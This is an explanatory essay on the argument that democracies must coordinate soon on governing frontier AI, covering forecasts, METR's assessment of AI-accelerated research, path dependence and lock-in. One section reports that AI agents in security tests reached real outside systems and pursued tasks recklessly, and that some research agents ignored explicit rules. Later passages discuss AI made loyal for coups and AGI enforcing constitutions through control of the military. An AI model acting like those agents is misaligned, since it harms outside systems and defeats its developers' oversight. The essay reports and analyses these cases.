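# The "critical window" argument for coordinated democratic governance of frontier AI

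## What is the critical window argument?

The critical window argument is that democratic countries should act together in the next few years to govern the most advanced artificial intelligence, because choices made about AI in this short period will have unusually large and lasting effects. Since 2024, academics, European think tanks and the AI company Anthropic have published versions of it. Its proponents differ on what will end the period, and they use "democratic governance" to mean two different things.

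*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Transformative AI* means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), and the latter phrase appears throughout the debate.

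*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from advanced chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Governments are interested in it because they can measure it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes compute as a measurable bottleneck that defines who participates in AI innovation. A state that controls the supply of chips therefore has some control over who can build frontier AI. It would be much harder to get that control by restricting ideas.

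*Leverage* is how much a given effort can change the long-run outcome. Suppose a law on safety testing would cut the chance of a disaster by four percentage points if it took effect this year, but by only one point if it took effect in 2031. The same effort to pass it would have four times as much leverage now as in 2031. A *critical window* is a period when leverage is much higher than it will be later.

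### The premises

Proponents rarely lay their reasoning out in steps, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Action before it arrives counts for more than the same action afterwards.
3. Democracies now hold advantages in AI, above all in chips and leading models, that may not last.
4. No democracy can use those advantages well alone.

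Therefore democracies should coordinate on frontier AI now.

The first premise requires only a serious possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon. A commentary in TIME concedes that no one knows how long remains until AGI, but still warns that the window for action "may be rapidly closing". These claims are compatible, because someone who thinks transformative AI has a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2030 still has reason to prepare now if preparing afterwards would be worth little.

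That proviso is the second premise, and the argument depends mostly on it. Early action must change the outcome more than later action would, even after allowing for what lawmakers would learn by waiting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a slightly different claim when it tells policymakers that adjusting policy now is easier than scrambling later. In the invented example, if today's lawmakers had only an even chance of writing a testing law that works, and lawmakers in 2031 would be sure to get it right, the advantage of acting now would shrink from four-to-one to two-to-one. If today's chance were low enough, the advantage would disappear.

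The other two premises are needed to get from "somebody should act soon" to "democracies should act together". The third is that democracies have a lead but could lose it. Both parts must be true, because if the lead is secure there is no hurry, and if it has already gone there is nothing to pool. The fourth is that the United States cannot govern frontier AI alone, even though the leading companies are based there. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that coordinating governments would choose good rules.

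### Where the argument came from

Early versions of the argument focused more on citizens than on China. Lazar and Pascal (2024) took up the subject in February of that year in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, after the largest technology companies had declared AGI their goal. In *AGI and Democracy*, a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, they warn that if the affected public does not shape the AGI agenda now, it may never get the chance.

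Anthropic then made the geopolitical form of the argument. In the company's February 2025 statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris, Amodei wrote that time was short, that democracies had to keep the lead, and that a "country of geniuses" might exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, said that the United States and its allies had "only a limited period of time" to secure their advantage over China before transformative AI arrives, which the company expects by 2028. In June Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power) held for another year or two, and he called for a coalition of democracies to prepare for it.

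The earliest date in these forecasts was one or two years away in early 2025 and was still one or two years away in mid-2026. This does not refute the forecast, since Amodei's original range ran to 2030, but it is a reason to rely on the whole range rather than its earliest date.

The fullest academic statement of the argument appeared between Amodei's two texts. In *Before AGI arrives*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Vladimír Šucha (2025), a former head of the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, gives democratic societies three to five years, from 2025 to 2030, to establish effective governance before AGI may emerge. His central reason is that AI capabilities advance exponentially while democratic institutions respond at the traditional pace of policy. He adds that power is concentrating in private technology corporations, which by his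 figures control 85 to 90 percent of AI's computing resources and talent, while public investment lags far behind private funding.

Šucha proposes new forms of governance, public investment of €5 billion a year, mechanisms for international coordination, and action on risks before they materialise. If democracies miss the window, he sees a risk of permanent democratic disempowerment, entrenched inequalities of power, and irreversible dangers to safety as AI systems potentially surpass people in critical areas of government. In a separate essay, *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, he argues that part of this is already happening, as AI weakens the judgement that good government depends on.

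The 85 to 90 percent figure compares private companies with the public sector, so it is evidence that power is concentrating, but not that democracies hold an advantage. These two premises are also in tension. Anthropic credits the democratic lead to an exceptionally innovative group of companies in democratic countries, but these may be the same companies whose hold on compute and talent worries Šucha. The figure also combines computing resources, which an analyst can count in chips, with talent, which is harder to measure.

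His end date is only as reliable as the AGI forecast behind it. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider arrival plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. On that view, Šucha's window closes about when the likely period begins, and Europe might have much longer than five years. His €5 billion a year would total €25 billion over five years and would buy public capacity whether or not AGI arrived as forecast.

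### What closes the window

Four different mechanisms hide behind the one metaphor, and each sets its own deadline.

| Version | The window closes when | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI becomes too capable or fast-moving to oversee | Before AI systems do most AI research | Build the means to slow the frontier |
| Entrenchment | Rules, markets and holders of power have settled | No single date; later is harder, even if AI progress stalls | Public investment, limits on concentration, rules that are easy to revise |
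| Attention | The public and politicians lose interest | Set by politics | Pass what is ready while support lasts |
| Lead | Democracies lose their advantage in chips and models | When rivals catch up | Export controls and protection of models |

The clearest statement of the capability version from outside the companies is *The closing window for AI governance*, published around mid-2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. It starts from two trends estimated by the research group Epoch AI. The computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give an "effective" gain of 12 to 15 times a year. If AI systems take over more of the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, years of progress could fit into months and a rule could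 be obsolete within months of taking effect. The multiplication is sound, but it measures what goes into training and doesn't show how fast the resulting systems become harder to supervise.

Some employees of frontier AI companies share this worry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them signed in July 2026, describes a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. They want the option to buy time, which a state can use only if the tools exist before it needs them.

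In the entrenchment version of the argument, the window can close even if AI does not improve further. The Centre for Future Generations believes today's systems could change labour markets and the distribution of power without further breakthroughs. Demos Helsinki's *Framework for democratic AI governance* (2026) describes a few large companies gaining control of data collection, compute and the platforms where the public gets its information. Tom Davidson, an analyst of AI's long-term effects, extends the concern to political and military power in an interview with ECPS, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*.

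But governments can also entrench their own mistakes if they rush. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend. Although the Centre for Future Generations thinks the window is narrowing, it warns that the Act may have come too early and tied institutions to a path that AI does not follow.

Amodei closes his June essay with a different kind of window, a "window of opportunity" that opened only recently. Evidence of danger, AI's first economic effects and a public backlash against unregulated AI have made policymakers unusually open to acting. This window depends on the political mood rather than on when transformative AI arrives, so a sensible response is to legislate before the mood passes. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues instead that rapid progress towards global governance may become feasible only in a crisis,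 when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. If so, the useful work now is to have plans ready. Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, is more pessimistic about waiting, because he expects the deployment of AGI to disrupt politics so much that sound, forward-looking policy becomes unlikely.

The version of the argument about keeping a lead comes mostly from Anthropic. It holds that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities if they act now, and that decisions made this year will determine whether they do. It calls for tighter export controls (legal limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries) and action against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

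Confusing the versions has practical consequences because their remedies conflict. People who fear runaway capability want the frontier to slow down, while those who fear losing the lead want democracies to stay ahead and adopt AI faster. According to Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay, Amodei wants democracies to move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully to avoid catastrophe. These goals are compatible if a lead gives democracies time to work on safety. A country 18 months ahead could in principle use some of those months for safety before a rival caught up, and Anthropic contends that a neck-and-neck race would make safety measures harder. It is unclear whether anyone would use a lead that way. The attention and entrenchment versions also conflict, since a first law that lawmakers write quickly to catch the public mood may remain in force for a decade.

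### Two meanings of "democratic governance"

In the first meaning, governance is democratic because the countries that make the rules together are democracies. Anthropic writes that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the norms of advanced AI. One example is Amodei's coalition, a group of states that align their AI rules, share technology with each other and withhold it from rivals.

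The second meaning is *public control*, governance that answers to citizens. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Their assembly would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of national governments and AI companies. It would presumably include citizens of China, which a coalition of democracies would exclude.

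Either kind of democratic governance can exist without the other. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision Is Still Ours*, Görgen (2026), an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, describes how the United States spent the summer of 2026 building a system of AI oversight through executive power, including an order that took a frontier model off the world market. Görgen points out that no legislature voted on any of it. A group of elected governments could extend that system across the democratic world, which would fully satisfy the first meaning but do nothing for the second. Conversely, a public that answered no to Lazar and Pascal's question would be choosing to give up the lead that the first meaning is supposed to protect.

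The third premise, that the advantage may not last, depends on which meaning is used. A coalition's advantage is its stock of chips and models, while citizens' advantage is closer to the fact that rulers need them. Anthropic observes that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove this dependence. Amodei applies similar reasoning domestically, arguing that trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to an unlawful order. For this reason he wants checks on both governments and companies, and would require members of his proposed coalition to reject AI-powered repression. A coalition could therefore make some public control a condition of entry, but forming a coalition would not by itself create that control.

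### Who has a commercial stake

Anthropic sells frontier models. Tighter export controls, a crackdown on distillation and support for American AI exports would all hold back its Chinese competitors or widen its market, so the lead version of the argument is the one that best matches the company's interest. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, attacks the May paper on other grounds, as a set of unquestioned beliefs whose holders are unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

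Some of Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money, notably compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block the release of a dangerous model. Within five weeks, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a design for AI oversight, and Görgen still sees the resulting institutions as "pre-designed by the regulated". A company can sincerely accept a rule that burdens it and still gain from having written the rule. Hanley and Rao (2026) raise a similar suspicion about pacing in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, where they dismiss the leading AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* also have a stake, but it would seem to favour speed, and they asked for the means to slow down.

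None of Šucha, Lazar, Pascal, Landemore and Tang sells a frontier model, and neither does the Centre for Future Generations. Šucha founded ResilientCore, a platform on human agency in the age of AI, so he has an interest in the subject, though not in any model. The capability and entrenchment versions of the argument therefore do not rest on the companies' reasoning, but they do rely on the companies for dates. The first reason Lazar and Pascal give for the public to care about AGI now is that the people building it expect to succeed in two to five years.

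## How soon could AI become much harder to govern?

The capability version of the argument ties its deadline to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Until late 2026, most of the evidence on how far this had gone came from AI companies themselves. In November, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, published an outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

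### How AI research could speed itself up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the end point, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. But AI could become much harder to regulate well before then.

The loop starts when a company trains a model that is good at writing code and running experiments. The company's researchers use the model before its public release and test more ideas each week. Some of those ideas make training more efficient, so the next model is better or arrives sooner. That model then does a larger share of the research on its successor.

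Suppose a law takes three years to pass, about as long as the EU's AI Act took. If AI progresses at twice its old pace, those three years would bring as much progress as six years did before. If the pace then doubled each year, they would bring as much as fourteen (two in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third). Regulators would also be working from old information, because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it.

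Several things could slow the loop. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, examines the two most important in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats a model's overall capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. AI research assistance speeds up only algorithmic progress, which must therefore become much more than twice as fast for the pace of overall progress to double.

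In the Epoch AI trends described earlier, training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings, and algorithms improve threefold, or 1.6 doublings, for a total of 3.8 doublings a year. To double that total to 7.6 with compute growing as before, algorithms would have to supply 5.4 doublings a year, about 3.4 times their old rate. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

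Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, if labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that the overall pace of research would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which is close to the low end of this range. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates that the required speed-up in labour today is perhaps tenfold.

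By the same arithmetic, a company that had doubled its pace would find it harder to accelerate further. On the Epoch trends, doubling overall progress requires labour to speed up about 11 times. Quadrupling it would require about 66 times, even if new ideas did not become harder to find. The model is crude, and a different balance between labour and compute would change these numbers a great deal.

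Limited data could also slow AI progress. Developers can cheaply train and test models on tasks where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, but they have no comparable way to check a model's judgement about which research problem deserves a year's work.

### What METR saw, and what it could not publish

METR's team had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. The team also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

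Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main published measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

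The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, which may be more relevant than 2 for a regulator who cares about the whole frontier. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make its later progress look faster by comparison.

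METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its original pace without AI.

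The public version of the report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it said the details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR chose its own methods and conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, so the headline finding does not rest on Anthropic's word alone, but outsiders cannot check it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which bears directly on the length of the window. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

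Anthropic's disclosures had already lagged behind what it knew. Brinsa recounts that the public version of its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, with a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

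That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules. Cotra sets out its two conditions: Anthropic must observe *or expect* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

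Anthropic says it expects a doubling, and METR says one has probably happened already. They may differ partly because METR compared the past year with an average that included Anthropic's slow stretch, while the policy compares it with the fastest earlier period. A company could double its average pace without doubling its fastest pace. Cotra interprets the evidence to mean that Anthropic had already passed the policy's threshold.

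### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If experiments are half of what research needs, an AI system that wastes fewer of them eases the main constraint on the loop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this directly with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed AI agent wrote and ran all the code, to separate judgement about experiments from programming skill.

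Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the standard, and models were scored by how much compute they needed to match it. A model that matches an expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours gets a multiplier of two.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

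The quality of the final result shows no such acceleration. Without adjusting for compute, models' final scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period from 2023. Models now reach a good answer much faster, but the best answer they can reach has kept improving at the same pace. Both matter for the speed of research, but the quality of the best answer probably matters more for whether AI can make the discoveries that keep the loop going.

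The tasks also suit machines because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 final submissions by models for original ideas and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the lack of originality may be due as much to the tasks as to the models.

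TasteVal starts from a given problem, but evidence on choosing and carrying out a whole project is much less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors clearly rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, responded to criticism by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

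Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The main agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores only 0.84 on TasteVal, so newer models might do better. But other tests point the same way. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

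The loop is therefore running, though people still choose most of the problems. This is enough to shorten the time regulators have. Whether it leads to runaway acceleration depends on how soon models learn to choose problems themselves, and there is little evidence on that.

### How the forecasts have moved

Published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are hard to compare because they refer to different events. A company could automate nearly all of its own research before AI could do most other cognitive work. *Superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, would normally come later still.

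| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2025 | "Country of geniuses" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | AGI | Plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Transformative AI | By 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, standard settings | Cited October 2026 | Superintelligence | Median of mid-2030 |
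| AI Futures Model, with the trend from Jaffe and Sherburn | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Median of late 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. This moved the median date for superintelligence about 19 months earlier and raised the probability that better research judgement alone could sustain runaway progress from 51 to 88 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgement improves as fast in a large company's research as on eight small tasks.

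Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", which would be late 2027. But the acceleration might not compound, because in her own model new ideas become harder to find.

Forecasters who track AI closely have mostly erred on the slow side in 2026. In January, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours about half the time. Within weeks, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, up from five. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was becoming less reliable. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15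 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

The boldest forecasts have erred in the other direction, by being too early. Amodei's earliest date has almost passed without the "country of geniuses" he predicted. Forecasters may also interpret the same question differently. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants understood a threefold acceleration of AI progress differently, even though the organisers had worked with experts to define it.

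The newer evidence is consistent with the range given by Negele and colleagues, which allowed for an earlier arrival, but it makes the early end more likely. However, this evidence concerns the speed of AI research, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other tasks. A government using the range to plan would now be unwise to treat 2030 as the earliest date or to plan only for 2027.

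### When agents left their tests

Oversight can fail before any of these dates arrive. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their AI agents had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In September the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta and Google confirmed incidents involving their own models, and METR investigated how agents behaved and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

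These incidents were failures of ordinary precautions as much as of the models. Checking the network settings would have prevented Anthropic's four. No agent became impossible to stop, so the incidents are weak evidence that AI is already beyond control. They do show that, in these tests, developers could not rely on the boundaries they set for their most capable systems. The public learned about Anthropic's incidents because Anthropic disclosed them. If the time between models shrinks, staff will have less time to find mistakes like these before a stronger system runs in the same setup.

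### The case that society sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against short deadlines in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, rather than as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

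Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a year of much faster progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of AI progress will. In medicine, for example, AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but each drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. An AI system ten times better at chemistry would not make patients in a trial respond any sooner. To shorten the trials, someone would have to redesign them and persuade regulators to accept the new method.

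Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. This expectation leads the critics to concentrate on slowing capabilities down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they would put much more effort into reforming institutions and into *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. If they are right, there is no single date after which AI becomes ungovernable, and governments can learn from its effects as they appear.

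Economic data fit this view so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in non-farm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. An AI-driven transformation of ordinary work should eventually show up in that number, but has not yet. AI's effect on productivity has also been hard to measure directly. In an early-2025 experiment, METR found that experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI tools. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much faster.

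Businesses have good reason to hold back from using unreliable models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored explicit rules on how to spend their time and how long their papers could be. Small error rates also compound. If a firm chains together ten steps, each with a 97 percent chance of success, all ten will succeed only about three times in four. The firm will want people to check the work, which slows it down.

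All of this is evidence against a sudden transformation of the economy. It is much weaker evidence against the capability version, because the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest inside AI companies. The staff who build the models are also their first users, and an AI research team doesn't need a clinical trial before it changes how it works. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it doesn't measure the company's overall progress. But it does suggest that research at a frontier company can speed up while national productivity barely changes.

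Some of the gravest risks also don't require wide adoption. A single group could use a capable model for a cyberattack, and a developer could lose control of a system it had never released. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 did so without any business having to reorganise around them. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why resilience matters, since a well-defended society suffers less from an attack, whoever carries it out. But resilience has to spread through the same slow organisations that hold back AI's benefits. A hospital that needs years to adopt a diagnostic tool may also need years to replace its vulnerable software, and it could be attacked in the meantime.

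## Why would rules made early count for more than rules made later?

Political scientists have good reasons to think that early choices often have larger effects than later ones, as the argument's second premise requires. AI could make those effects last longer. Whether this outweighs the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the opportunity is disappearing compared with how fast lawmakers are learning.

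### How early choices become hard to reverse

Social scientists call the lasting influence of early choices *path dependence*. Many use the term loosely to mean that history matters. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses it more narrowly, for processes in which each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder.

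He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from 50 to 67 percent. By the hundredth draw, if the colours are roughly even, another red ball raises the share by only about half a percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody could have predicted at what level, and a second urn would probably settle at a different one.

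Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur. Setting up is expensive, people get better at what they already do, an option becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people back the option they expect to win. All four could apply to a law on testing AI models. A company would pay for a testing department and learn to pass the required tests. It would then prefer other countries to adopt the same tests, and their governments might adopt them because they expected them to become the standard. A new test developed five years later would have to be better than the old one by enough to justify the cost of switching.

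The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that markets usually escape from bad paths, because investors who foresee a better technology can profit by backing it. Pierson replied that this corrective is much weaker in politics. Nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build one. Politicians also have short time horizons, and most political systems are designed to make existing rules hard to change.

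This supports only half of the entrenchment version. It explains why an early rule could have a large effect, but not why that effect would be good, since the option that wins may be worse than one that lost. Pierson accepts that knowing about path dependence may not help policymakers much if they cannot identify it in advance.

How early a choice comes in the process also matters, and the process may have started long before anyone tried to regulate it. A few companies dominated cloud computing before any legislature drafted a frontier AI law, so a rule on who may own data centres would already be late. Rules on how to test frontier models are much newer, and a government could still shape them easily.

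In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) call the periods in which paths begin *critical junctures*. They define these as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. "Short" is relative to how long the effects last, so Šucha's window of three to five years would count as short if its effects lasted for decades. But a period can be critical for one institution and not for another, and it can end with the old arrangement restored.

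Capoccia and Kelemen also think that powerful people usually decide what happens at a critical juncture, whereas the urn depends on chance. They give the example of driving on the right, which became the official rule in Paris in 1794 and spread across much of Europe through Napoleon's conquests. A coalition of democracies that agreed on a common standard for AI would use power in a similar way, but without military conquest.

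The distinction between a critical juncture and a *tipping point* creates a problem for the capability version of the argument. At a tipping point, a cause that has built up over a long time crosses a threshold and produces rapid change. A government would still have reason to act just before the threshold, because it might prevent the change, but it could not assume that its efforts would achieve more then than they would have earlier. If computing power and better algorithms accumulate until AI can do most AI research, then action in 2020 might have achieved as much as action in 2027.

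Scholars normally identify critical junctures in hindsight. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* finds that the competing definitions share a focus on events in the distant past that had a crucial effect on later outcomes. Calling the next few years a critical juncture is therefore a forecast that later choices will matter less. That forecast could be wrong, because institutions can also change gradually. In layering, for example, lawmakers add new rules on top of old ones without replacing them. If AI law develops this way, lawmakers will have many chances to improve it.

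### How AI could make outcomes last

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very hard to reverse. Philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) discusses a more exact definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill points out that this definition doesn't sharply separate lock-in from strong path dependence.

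Lock-in can start with concentrated ownership. A company that leads in AI can use its profits to buy the chips for its next model and its influence to resist rules that would help competitors. If AI also speeds up AI research, MacAskill expects that a small lead for one country or alliance could soon become decisive. He also describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for 10 years might use that time to develop the means to hold it for another 20, and then another 40. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

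Governments can become dependent on a few suppliers without such advanced AI. According to the Centre for Future Generations, large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from entire regions to win concessions. These threats become more serious as hospitals and ministries come to rely on a company's models. A government that waits until then to regulate may have to choose between its rule and the service, whereas earlier it could have refused the supplier's terms with little disruption. This is probably the strongest reason to act early, because it applies to AI systems that already exist. It is also a reason to keep other suppliers available, which a safety law alone would not do.

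Automated enforcement could produce the most durable kind of lock-in. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a developer could engineer AI workers to be loyal to a single person or group, which might make coups possible even in established democracies. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
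2. It gives the AGI enough control over military and police systems to stop anyone from breaking the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it as we do today. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's AI systems. The method would work as well for a dictatorship as for a liberal constitution, so it would matter a great deal who controls the first such system.

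In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to an earlier version of this view, complaining that MacAskill combines two very different processes. In one, a lasting power takes over the world and prevents any deviation from its values. In the other, no one takes over, but the most competitive values eventually become the most common. Early rules might prevent a takeover, but they would do much less about competition, because the same values might win whatever lawmakers decided at the start.

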